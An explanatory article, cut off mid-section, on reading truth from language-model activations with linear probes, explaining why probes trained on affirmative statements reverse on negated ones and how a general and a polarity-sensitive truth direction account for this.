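# Truth directions and negation in language models of different sizes

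## How truth is read from activations, and why "not" is a test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers have searched for a signal of whether a statement is true. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and, in this case, labels the statement "true" or "false". Much of the interest comes from lie detection, because language models produce falsehoods in confident prose, and if a model is asked whether its last sentence was true, its answer may also be false.

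Probes do well on plain factual sentences, but in some models a probe that separates true from false almost perfectly gets nearly all of the same sentences wrong once "not" is added. This raises the question of whether the probe was detecting truth, and whether the answer changes with model size.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first splits a sentence such as "Paris is in France." into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible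 next token. An activation here is the vector for one token at one layer. In LLaMA3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, it consists of 4,096 numbers.

Information moves only from left to right. The activation at "Paris" cannot depend on whether the sentence is true, because "France" comes later. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, therefore probe the end of the sentence, where the activation can depend on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this by copying activations between a model's runs on true and false sentences. In the two smaller LLaMA-2 models, the activation at the closing punctuation mark held information about the whole statement. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it did so for sentences about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

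To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer of the language model, feeds the model labelled sentences one at a time, and records that layer's activation at the final token of each. A thousand sentences give a thousand labelled points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it has not seen, ideally of a different kind from the training sentences.

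### Directions and scores

If the true sentences lie mostly on one side of that space and the false ones on the other, some direction *w* runs from the false side to the true side. Researchers call it a truth direction. To score a sentence with activation *a*, they take the dot product *w · a*, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means the sentence lies further toward the true side, and researchers classify it as true if its score is above a threshold and false otherwise.

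Different training sets can yield different directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, *u · v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. It is useful for comparing truth directions across polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Researchers can look for one truth direction in affirmative statements alone (*t_A*) and another in negated statements alone (*t_N*). If the cosine similarity between the two is −1, moving toward "true" along one means moving toward "false" along the other.

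The most common measure of performance here is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement scored above every false one, and 0 means the reverse. Scores unrelated to truth give about 0.5.

An AUROC near 0 means that the activations separate true from false sentences cleanly but the probe has the sign backwards. Multiplying all the scores by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98. A probe that can't tell true from false has an AUROC of about 0.5. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is less informative because it also depends on the threshold. A probe that ranks every sentence correctly can still score 50% on a balanced test set if its threshold is so high that it labels every sentence false.

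### Four sentences about Paris

Suppose a probe detects only whether a city and a country go together, and is blind to "not".

| Sentence | Polarity | Truth | Score for "Paris goes with France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | affirmative | true | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | affirmative | false | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | negated | false | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | negated | true | 0 |

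The probe's AUROC is 1 on the affirmative pair and 0 on the negated pair. Across all four sentences pooled together, it is exactly 0.5, the same as for a probe with no information, so a pooled figure can hide a complete reversal.

The table also shows why affirmative sentences cannot settle what a probe detects. In the top two rows, "true" and "goes together" have the same value, and adding more cities and countries would not change that. When the sentence contains "not", the two values differ.

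Real probes come close to this caricature. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, although they were near perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 on. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar case in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. It uses d′, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in units of their spread. A probe trained on simple statements reached −1.28 and −1.43 on negated geographic ones, so in both models it scored false statements higher than true ones on average. The paper's interpretation is that the direction encoded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. Other probes on the same models separated true from false negated statements perfectly,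 so the activations did contain the information.

### The main kinds of probe

Logistic regression is the standard way to read truth from activations. It computes the probability that a statement is true as *σ*(*w · a* + *b*), where *a* is the activation vector and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The learned *w* gives a direction, and *b* sets the threshold along it. *w* can pick up anything that helps predict the training labels, whether or not it has to do with truth.

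A mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced, takes as its direction the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, *θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻, so it needs no such fitting. A variant also corrects for the spread of the data within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that this variant gives the same direction as logistic regression when the data are unlimited and the two classes are bell-shaped and equally spread. On real data the two directions can differ.

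A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the input activation and the true-or-false output. Unlike the linear probes, it can learn curved boundaries. But it has no single direction to inspect, so when it fails on a new kind of sentence, the cause is harder to identify.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, does without truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from pairs of statements that cannot both be true, mostly the same question answered "Yes" and "No". For a pair *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ they train a probe *p* to minimise

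[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The squared bracket pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The other term keeps the probe from settling at 0.5 for everything.

For the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the probe that detects only association gives 1 to both sentences, for a loss of 2. But a probe that detects only the absence of "not" gives 1 and 0, for a loss of zero, even though it doesn't detect truth. To keep the probe from relying on wording, Burns and colleagues subtract from each half of the pairs its own average activation before training. Without labels, the method also can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Their evaluation uses whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy is never below 50%. Across ten datasets, and leaving out one model that had already been trained on most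 of them, CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

### The test sentences

Most work on negation uses datasets that Marks and Tegmark built from fixed templates.

| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | 1,496 |
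| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[word]'. | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[word]'. | 354 |
| larger_than | [number] is larger than [number]. | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | [number] is smaller than [number]. | 1,980 |

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) gives the sizes of the affirmative city and translation sets, and each affirmative statement has one negated version. The sizes of the number sets follow from their recipe, which uses the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine except the multiples of ten. These 45 numbers make 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

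For the cities dataset, Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false sentence about each. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a probe couldn't exploit patterns such as sentences ending in "China" being mostly true. With neg_cities included, each city has the same four sentences as Paris in the example. For sp_en_trans, half the Spanish words were given their correct translation and half a random wrong one, and a Spanish speaker removed ambiguous cases by hand. The number sets don't contain the word "not", but swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth of every sentence, so they can be used to test whether trouble with opposites is limited to the negation word.

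### A truth classifier and its failure on "not"

The problem with negation came up as an objection to an earlier success, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell argued that predicting the next word should itself lead a model to register falsehood. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to remark that people once believed this, whereas after the true version it is more likely to move on to other planets. If the model registers this difference, a classifier should be able to extract it.

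They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their classifier, SAPLMA, was a multilayer perceptron with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about one subject, and repeated this for five layers of the language model. With Facebook's OPT-6.7b, the best layer was the 20th of 32, with an average accuracy of 71%. With LLaMA2-7b, the best layer was the 16th, with an average accuracy of 83%. Its accuracy by topic ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples gave an accuracy of about 54%.

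Testing on a held-out topic was a sensible precaution, but it changed the subject matter and barely changed the grammar. The paper also shows scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". The classifier correctly scored both as false. A classifier that detected only association would presumably have got the second one wrong. But the paper shows no score for a true sentence with "not" in it, so a classifier that treated every negated sentence as false would have done just as well on these.

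Azaria and Mitchell posted their paper in April 2023 and revised it in October. Levinstein and Herrmann responded to the first version in June. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and added a dataset of 10,000 sentences about capitals. They used only three late layers. They also reported the best of ten training runs, which favours the classifier, whereas the original paper averaged three runs. The original result held up on affirmative sentences, with accuracies from 69% to 97% depending on topic and layer.

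Then they negated sentences from two of the topics, scientific facts and companies, and ran two experiments. In the first, they trained the probe only on affirmative sentences from topics other than the one under test. In the second, the training set included the affirmative originals of the test sentences and the negated sentences from the other topic. The accuracies were as follows.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, affirmative training | Negated facts, mixed training | Companies | Negated companies, affirmative training | Negated companies, mixed training |
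|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

When the probes were trained on affirmative sentences, five of the six accuracies on negated sentences fell below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere, rather than a representation of truth. Their candidates for this feature include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". They compare the probes to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and sand in the pictures.

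A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated sentence as false, and since about half of them are true, it would score near 50%. A probe for association alone, if it kept its accuracy of about 82% on facts, would get about 82% of the negated sentences wrong and score near 18%. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% lies between these, so the reversal was real but partial, at least in these layers. Because the paper reports accuracies but no AUROC, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from a misplaced threshold.

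The two experiments also test different things. Training on affirmative sentences and testing on negated ones shows whether the direction learned from plain sentences also works with "not". Mixed training shows whether a probe can find a direction that works for both, given examples of both. The poor results of the mixed training are weak evidence against a truth representation, though Levinstein and Herrmann took them as further evidence against one. For the test on negated facts, the training data contained 550 negated sentences and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so the probe could ignore the negated sentences, about 3% of the total, and still fit the data well. When Marks and Tegmark trained on cities and neg_cities in equal parts, their probes improved on the negated Spanish translations, a topic absent from the training set.

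CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it. They trained it on sentences paired with their negations, which should suit a method built on consistency under negation. It reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect "not", which subtracting each group's average should have prevented. However, this probe had a hidden layer, and such a probe can use differences between the two groups that remain after their averages are made equal.

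Later work has only partly confirmed the failure. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested newer models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and found that negating the sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset left the AUROC of both linear and non-linear probes unchanged. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Bürger and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction learned from affirmative sentences. They argue that this direction mixes a truth signal that stays the same under negation with another that reverses.

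## Splitting truth into a general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger and colleagues write the activation of a statement as the sum of three parts. Two of them carry information about truth, and their relative size determines whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences reverses its predictions on negated ones.

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ t_G* + *τ p t_P*

Here *a* is the activation at the statement's final token. The truth label *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *μ* is the average activation over the statement's dataset, so it captures what the statements in that dataset have in common, such as their topic and template. The vector *t_G* is the general truth direction, and *t_P* is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Both have the same number of dimensions as *a* and are meant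 to be the same for every topic.

The sign in front of *t_G* depends only on whether the sentence is true. The sign in front of *t_P* is the product *τp*, so it is opposite for affirmative and negated sentences with the same truth value. The equation gives the following for the four sentences about Paris:

| Sentence | τ | p | τp | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | *μ*(cities) + *t_G* + *t_P* |
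| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | *μ*(cities) − *t_G* − *t_P* |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | *μ*(neg_cities) − *t_G* + *t_P* |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | *μ*(neg_cities) + *t_G* − *t_P* |

The *τp* column has the same pattern as the probe that detects only whether a city and a country go together, but this similarity alone doesn't show what *t_P* represents.

The affirmative and negated city sentences count as two datasets, each with its own mean. Subtracting these means removes the topic and any constant difference between sentences with and without "not", leaving each statement's displacement from the mean of its own dataset. Since each dataset contains about as many true statements as false ones, its mean lies about midway between the true and false groups.

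Half the difference between the true and the false row in each polarity gives the truth direction for that polarity.

*t_A* = *t_G* + *t_P*

*t_N* = *t_G* − *t_P*

Adding and subtracting these two equations gives *t_G* = (*t_A* + *t_N*)/2 and *t_P* = (*t_A* − *t_N*)/2. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computes one mass-mean direction from affirmative statements and one from negated statements, then takes their sum and difference.

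### The least-squares fit

Bürger and colleagues choose the *t_G* and *t_P* that make the equation's total squared error as small as possible over all training statements:

Σ |*a* − *μ* − *τ t_G* − *τ p t_P*|²

This is ordinary linear regression with two inputs, *τ* and *τp*, repeated for each entry of the activation vector. It has an exact solution, so it needs no iterative training. When the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, both directions are simple averages. *t_G* is the average of the activations after subtracting each dataset's mean from them and flipping the sign for false statements. *t_P* is calculated the same way, but the sign is flipped wherever *τp* is −1 instead.

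This regression predicts activations from labels, the reverse of what a classifier does. It estimates the average activations of true and false statements but is not optimized to separate the two groups. If individual statements scatter widely around these averages, *t_G* could describe the averages correctly and still classify badly, so the fit needs a separate test with AUROC.

The equation's main assumption is that the same two vectors, *t_G* and *t_P*, work for all topics. For a single topic it assumes almost nothing, because any two vectors *t_A* and *t_N* have a half-sum and a half-difference. One could compute *t_G* and *t_P* even if a model handled affirmative and negated sentences in completely unrelated ways. Bürger and colleagues use six topics in two polarities, which makes twelve true-minus-false differences, and the equation replaces all twelve with two vectors. They include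 the same number of statements from each dataset so that no topic dominates the fit.

A further claim is that *t_G* has substantial length. If *t_N* were exactly opposite *t_A*, *t_G* would be zero, and no amount of training data would produce a direction that works for both polarities.

The fit does not require *t_G* and *t_P* to be perpendicular. Their dot product is (|*t_A*|² − |*t_N*|²)/4, so they are perpendicular exactly when true and false statements are as far apart in negated sentences as in affirmative ones. Bürger and colleagues chose to make them perpendicular when drawing the plane in their plots.

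### Flip, chance or transfer

Suppose someone trains a mass-mean, or mean-difference, probe on affirmative sentences alone. Its direction is *t_A*. Applied to negated sentences, it gives true statements a higher average score than false ones if *t_A · t_N* is positive, and a lower one if it is negative. Writing out the product gives

*t_A · t_N* = (*t_G* + *t_P*) · (*t_G* − *t_P*) = |*t_G*|² − |*t_P*|².

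The cross terms cancel, so the result holds whatever the angle between *t_G* and *t_P*. The algebra adds to Bürger and colleagues' explanation by showing how the outcome depends on the two vectors' lengths. If *t_P* is longer, the probe reverses true and false on negated statements. If the lengths are equal, true and false negated statements have the same average score, and the probe does no better than chance. If *t_G* is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements without having been trained on any.

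When *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, *t_A* and *t_N* both have squared length |*t_G*|² + |*t_P*|², so the cosine between them is (|*t_G*|² − |*t_P*|²)/(|*t_G*|² + |*t_P*|²). Three made-up cases show how the cosine depends on the lengths of *t_G* and *t_P*.

| Length of *t_G* | Length of *t_P* | *t_A · t_N* | Cosine of *t_A* and *t_N* | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
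| 3 | 4 | 9 − 16 = −7 | −7/25 = −0.28 | flip |
| 4 | 4 | 16 − 16 = 0 | 0 | chance |
| 4 | 3 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 7/25 = 0.28 | transfer |

Even a weak negative cosine such as −0.28 can almost completely reverse a probe's ranking of negated statements. In the case with lengths 3 and 4, *t_A* has length 5. Measured along it, the average true and false affirmative statements are 10 units apart, and the negated ones are 2.8 units apart in the wrong order. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probe's AUROC on negated statements is about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 2, it is about 0.16. With the lengths swapped, the figures are 0.98 and 0.84. The relative lengths therefore determine whether the probe tends to rank negated statements correctly or in reverse, and more scatter within each group makes that ranking less consistent.

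A general truth direction can exist even when the flip occurs. In the same case, the average true and false statements are 6 units apart along *t_G*, in the right order, for both polarities. With a standard deviation of 1, a probe along *t_G* has an AUROC above 0.99. The general direction can therefore be recovered from training data that contain both polarities, even though a probe trained on affirmative sentences gets most negated ones backwards. Recovering it requires only that *t_G* be long enough to stand out from the scatter. For a mean-difference probe to transfer across negation, *t_G* must also be longer than *t_P*.

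In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark had already described the same three outcomes qualitatively. They imagine one feature that correlates with truth in two datasets, and another that correlates with truth in one and falsehood in the other. If the activations vary strongly only along the consistent feature, both datasets should separate along a common axis. If they vary strongly only along the inconsistent one, the datasets should separate in opposite directions. If both features are strong, the axes of separation should differ. Marks and Tegmark saw this when they plotted statements together with their negations and found the two axes roughly at right angles. The lengths of *t_G* and *t_P* quantify how strong the two features are.

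Vicidomini, an independent researcher, fitted the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. At layer 14, the cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* was −0.415. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Along *t_G*, the AUROC on negated facts was 0.954. If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, the cosine implies that *t_P* was about 1.5 times as long as *t_G*. This is an example of the flip case, though the general direction is still easy to recover.

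### Why logistic regression can give another answer

The condition on lengths holds exactly for the average scores of a mean-difference probe. It may not hold exactly for logistic regression, which also depends on the spread of the activations.

*The Geometry of Truth* uses a hypothetical example to show why logistic regression can miss the truth direction. In the example, truth shifts a model's activations along one direction, and an unrelated feature shifts them along another that isn't perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature therefore changes the scores along the truth direction and blurs the boundary between true and false. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting its own direction away from the unrelated feature. This improves classification on the training data, but the resulting direction is no longer the truth direction.

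Correcting for spread can greatly change a probe's performance on negated statements. In the earlier flip case, the lengths were 3 along *t_G* and 4 along *t_P*, so the mean-difference probe points in the direction (3, 4) in coordinates along these axes. The corrected probe, which agrees with logistic regression under ideal conditions, divides each coordinate by the variance along its axis. If the standard deviation is 1 along *t_G* and 2 along *t_P*, it points in the direction (3, 1). The truth direction for negated statements is (3, −4), and its dot product is 9 − 16 = −7 with the mean-difference probe but 9 − 4 = 5 with the corrected one. For bell-shaped groups, the AUROC on negated statements is about 0.12 for the mean-difference probe and about 0.975 for the corrected probe. Both are practically perfect on affirmative statements, so an affirmative test set would not reveal the difference.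 If the scatter were greater along *t_G*, the correction would give more weight to *t_P* and make a flip more likely.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two meanings of a feature's direction. The first is the direction an activation must move to change the feature's value. The second is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the two classes. The two coincide when other features are uncorrelated with the one of interest and lie at right angles to it, but otherwise they can differ. The vectors *t_G* and *t_P* are directions of the first kind, while logistic regression gives one of the second. Two researchers can therefore report different "truth directions" for the same model and layer without either being wrong.

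For the same reason, the plain cosine between two probes is only a rough guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic regression probes on different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and applied each probe to the other datasets. The plain cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%. The weighting helps because the activations had 8,192 entries but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, and differences between two probes along the remaining directions have no effect on their scores. The datasets differed in subject and kind of lying rather than in negation, but the argument about covariance applies to any pair of linear probes. A cosine of zero between *t_A*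 and *t_N* therefore predicts chance performance for a mean-difference probe, but doesn't determine how well a logistic regression probe will perform.

### The two directions in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct

Bürger and colleagues did their main analysis on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. Two of their six topics, cities and Spanish translations, came from Marks and Tegmark. The other four, chemical elements, animals, inventions and scientific facts, came from Azaria and Mitchell. They took activations from layer 12, where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the scatter within each group.

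Bürger and colleagues fitted *t_G* and *t_P* on five topics in both polarities and measured AUROC on the sixth, averaging over ten random samples of the training data. Along *t_G*, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along *t_P*, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. The AUROC was 0.98 when they projected the statements of all topics and both polarities onto *t_G* together. Logistic regression separated the statements about as well as *t_G* when they trained it on both polarities with the dataset means removed. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the method to a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity for a *t_G* fitted at layer 49.

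A direction found from affirmative statements alone separated true from false affirmative statements with little overlap, but true and false negated statements overlapped heavily along it. This looks more like the case where *t_G* and *t_P* have equal lengths than the case where true and false switch sides, and a measurement on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports this reading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that *t_G* and *t_P* each explained about 0.33 of the truth-related variance at layer 12. If the two are perpendicular, the variance each explains grows with the square of its length, so equal shares mean equal lengths and a cosine near zero between the affirmative and negated truth directions. The same paper argues that layer 12 is a transitional stage in the model's processing, so the balance may not hold at other layers.

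### Counting dimensions with principal components

A good AUROC along *t_G* shows that the direction is useful, but not how much of the truth signal the two directions capture together. To measure this, Bürger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on, and gives the share of the total variance along each.

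PCA applied directly to activations would mostly find differences between topics and between individual cities. To isolate the variation related to truth, Bürger and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's mean, which removes topic and sentence structure. They then averaged the true statements and the false statements in each dataset separately, which removes most of the variation among individual sentences and leaves two points per dataset. Six affirmative datasets give twelve points, and adding their negated versions gives twenty-four.

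With affirmative statements only, the first component explained about 60% of the variance and the later ones much less, which is consistent with a single dominant direction *t_A*. With both polarities, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and no third component stood out. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with *t_G*, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with *t_P*.

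The agreement is informative because PCA doesn't use polarity labels, but it tells us less about the exact position of the two axes. If *t_G* and *t_P* were perpendicular and equal in length, the points would vary equally in every direction within the plane, and PCA could just as well return *t_A* and *t_N* or any other perpendicular pair. The components line up closely with *t_G* and *t_P*, with *t_G* first, which suggests that *t_G* was at least slightly longer at this layer.

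The 60% figure is a share of the variance that remains after averaging. In the raw activations, the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance, since most of what an activation contains has nothing to do with truth. Even in the averaged data, up to 40% of the variance lies outside the plane, so the twelve true-minus-false differences are similar across topics but not identical, and the two shared vectors only approximate them.

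### The choice of axes

Bürger and colleagues considered using *t_A* and *t_N*, which span the same plane as *t_G* and *t_P*. One would first determine whether a statement is affirmative or negated and then apply the appropriate direction. They rejected this approach because of number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". These sentences are grammatically affirmative, so under the equation with *p* = +1, true and false ones should separate along *t_A*. But in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct they separated only along *t_G*, as if *p* were zero and the *t_P* term dropped out of the equation.

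Such statements are simpler to describe with *t_G* and *t_P* than with *t_A* and *t_N*, because only one of the two directions is needed. With *t_A* and *t_N*, the description would need equal amounts of both, and sorting statements by polarity first would leave these without a good category. This simplicity can't show that the model itself computes with *t_G* and *t_P*, since every point in the plane has coordinates in either system. Number comparisons also behave differently across models. In LLaMA-2-13B, *The Geometry of Truth* found that "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences separated in opposite directions, much as affirmative and negated sentences do elsewhere.

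The grammatical label does matter for the polarity direction, which is easy to confuse with *t_P*. This direction separates affirmative from negated statements, whether they are true or false. Bürger and colleagues denote it by a bold **p**, the same letter as the label in their equation. The signs of the scores for the Paris sentences show how the two directions differ. Scores for *t_P* are measured from the centre of each dataset, and scores for the polarity direction from the centre of all four sentences.

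| Sentence | Score along *t_P* | Score along the polarity direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | + |
| Paris is not in France | + | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | − | − |

A probe along *t_P* gives the same average score to affirmative and negated statements, so on its own it can't detect "not". Fitting the polarity direction requires activations that still include the dataset means, because subtracting them removes the difference between affirmative and negated statements. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to answers to yes-or-no questions, fits the two truth directions first and then learns the polarity direction from the original activations by logistic regression. True and false statements separate along *t_G* in both polarities, but the best threshold differs slightly,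 so Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, uses the polarity direction to adjust it.

The literature often fails to distinguish *t_P* from a direction that encodes sentence polarity. Vicidomini calls *t_A* − *t_N* the "polarity direction", although by construction it is *t_P*. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also uses this name for *t_P* and concludes, from the dominance of *t_P* in early layers, that probes there mainly capture sentence polarity. The definitions do not support that wording, because a dominant *t_P* means that the probes pick up a signal that separates true from false within each polarity, with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements.

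### At least two dimensions

Bürger and colleagues note that they have shown only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional. Other kinds of statement might reveal further structure, linear or not, and it might differ between models. When they repeated the PCA with statements joined by "and" or "or" and with German translations, they again found no significant third component. But another of their experiments found something outside the plane.

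Bürger and colleagues removed the components along *t_G* and *t_P* from the training activations and looked for a new truth direction in what was left. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but a direction learned from affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. This points to features that correlate with truth only within one topic. A direction may succeed on cities partly because of such features, which is one reason to train on several topics in equal numbers. When the training set also included statements joined by "and", the new direction worked on statements with "and" and "or" about other topics, so there is some general truth-related structure beyond the two directions. It appears to be minor, because a direction trained on simple affirmative and negated statements already handles these sentences well, and adding them to its training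 data improved it only marginally.

Studies using other methods have also reported more than one dimension, but not always of the same kind. *Truth is Universal* treats falsehood as the exact opposite of truth within each polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained multiclass probes with one direction for "is true" and another for "is false", and found that the two were not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be close to 1 if they lay on one axis, was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for another. This second dimension has no evident connection with negation, so it would be wrong to equate it with *t_P*.

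Ying and colleagues extracted five truth directions at right angles to one another from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first direction had accuracies between 85% and 100% depending on the dataset, and the later ones also did well throughout. More than one direction can therefore separate true from false across subjects, but this does not establish five separate truth signals of the kind in Bürger and colleagues' equation. The direction a logistic regression probe finds usually differs from the one along which truth displaces the activations, so removing it leaves part of that displacement, which the next probe can use.

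## What the polarity-sensitive direction represents

Bürger and colleagues' equation defines *t_P* by the label *τp*, and the fit is the same regardless of why the activations shift with that label. In the Paris sentences, *τp* is +1 when the sentence mentions France and −1 when it mentions Japan. The model might represent that Paris and France are associated, or that "France" is a likely word in that position. It might also compute whether the sentence is true and then combine the result with the presence of "not".

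These readings place *t_P* at different points in the computation. The model needs something like association to work out whether a sentence is true, but it could combine truth with "not" only after working that out. The readings also have different implications for number comparisons, which contain no "not" and no pair of words that obviously belong together.

| Reading of *t_P* | When it should appear | Number comparisons along *t_P* |
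|---|---|---|
| The two terms are closely associated | before the model has applied "not" | true and false do not separate |
| The text is probable | once the model can estimate the next word | true score higher, if the model finds them more probable |
| Exclusive-or of truth and "not" | after *t_G* | true score higher |

### Close association

The association reading comes from Marks and Tegmark, who describe one feature that keeps its sign across two datasets and another whose sign reverses. For cities and neg_cities, their example of the reversing feature is "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China".

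If this account is right, training on both datasets should help, because a probe can't rely on a feature that has the wrong sign for half the data. The reported improvement is evidence that some feature reverses sign, but it doesn't identify which one, because probability and the exclusive-or reverse in the same way and would lead to the same improvement.

The better argument for association is that it takes less computation than truth. To compute association, the model has to retrieve Paris's country and compare it with the last word. To compute truth, it must also account for "not". Association should therefore appear in earlier layers than truth, and *t_P* does dominate the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

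Two experiments on how models process negation fit this order. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) copied activations between runs of GPT-2 Small, an early, very small language model, and traced its sensitivity to negation mainly to layers 4 to 6, in the middle of the network. The evidence is modest because disabling the responsible components weakened the sensitivity on the paper's template sentences but slightly strengthened it on natural text.

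*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise supports a claim. It transferred part of the model's internal state from one claim to another and measured how often the true-or-false answer matched the prediction.

| Model | Where the transfer took place | Same polarity | Opposite polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini Instruct | last token of the claim | 86.6% | 62.0% |
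| Phi-4 Mini Instruct | answer token | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | last token of the claim | 92.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | answer token | 94.6% | 91.4% |

How the transferred state affected the answer still depended on polarity at the end of the claim, but hardly did by the answer token. One would expect this if the model first represents a relation and later combines it with polarity. But the relation here is between a premise and a claim that are both in the prompt, whereas the association reading of *t_P* concerns facts the model recalls from training.

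### Text probability

A language model's main task is to predict text, so it plausibly represents how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them.

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 |

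The sign changes with "not", as it does for *t_P*. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, and that completion makes the sentence false.

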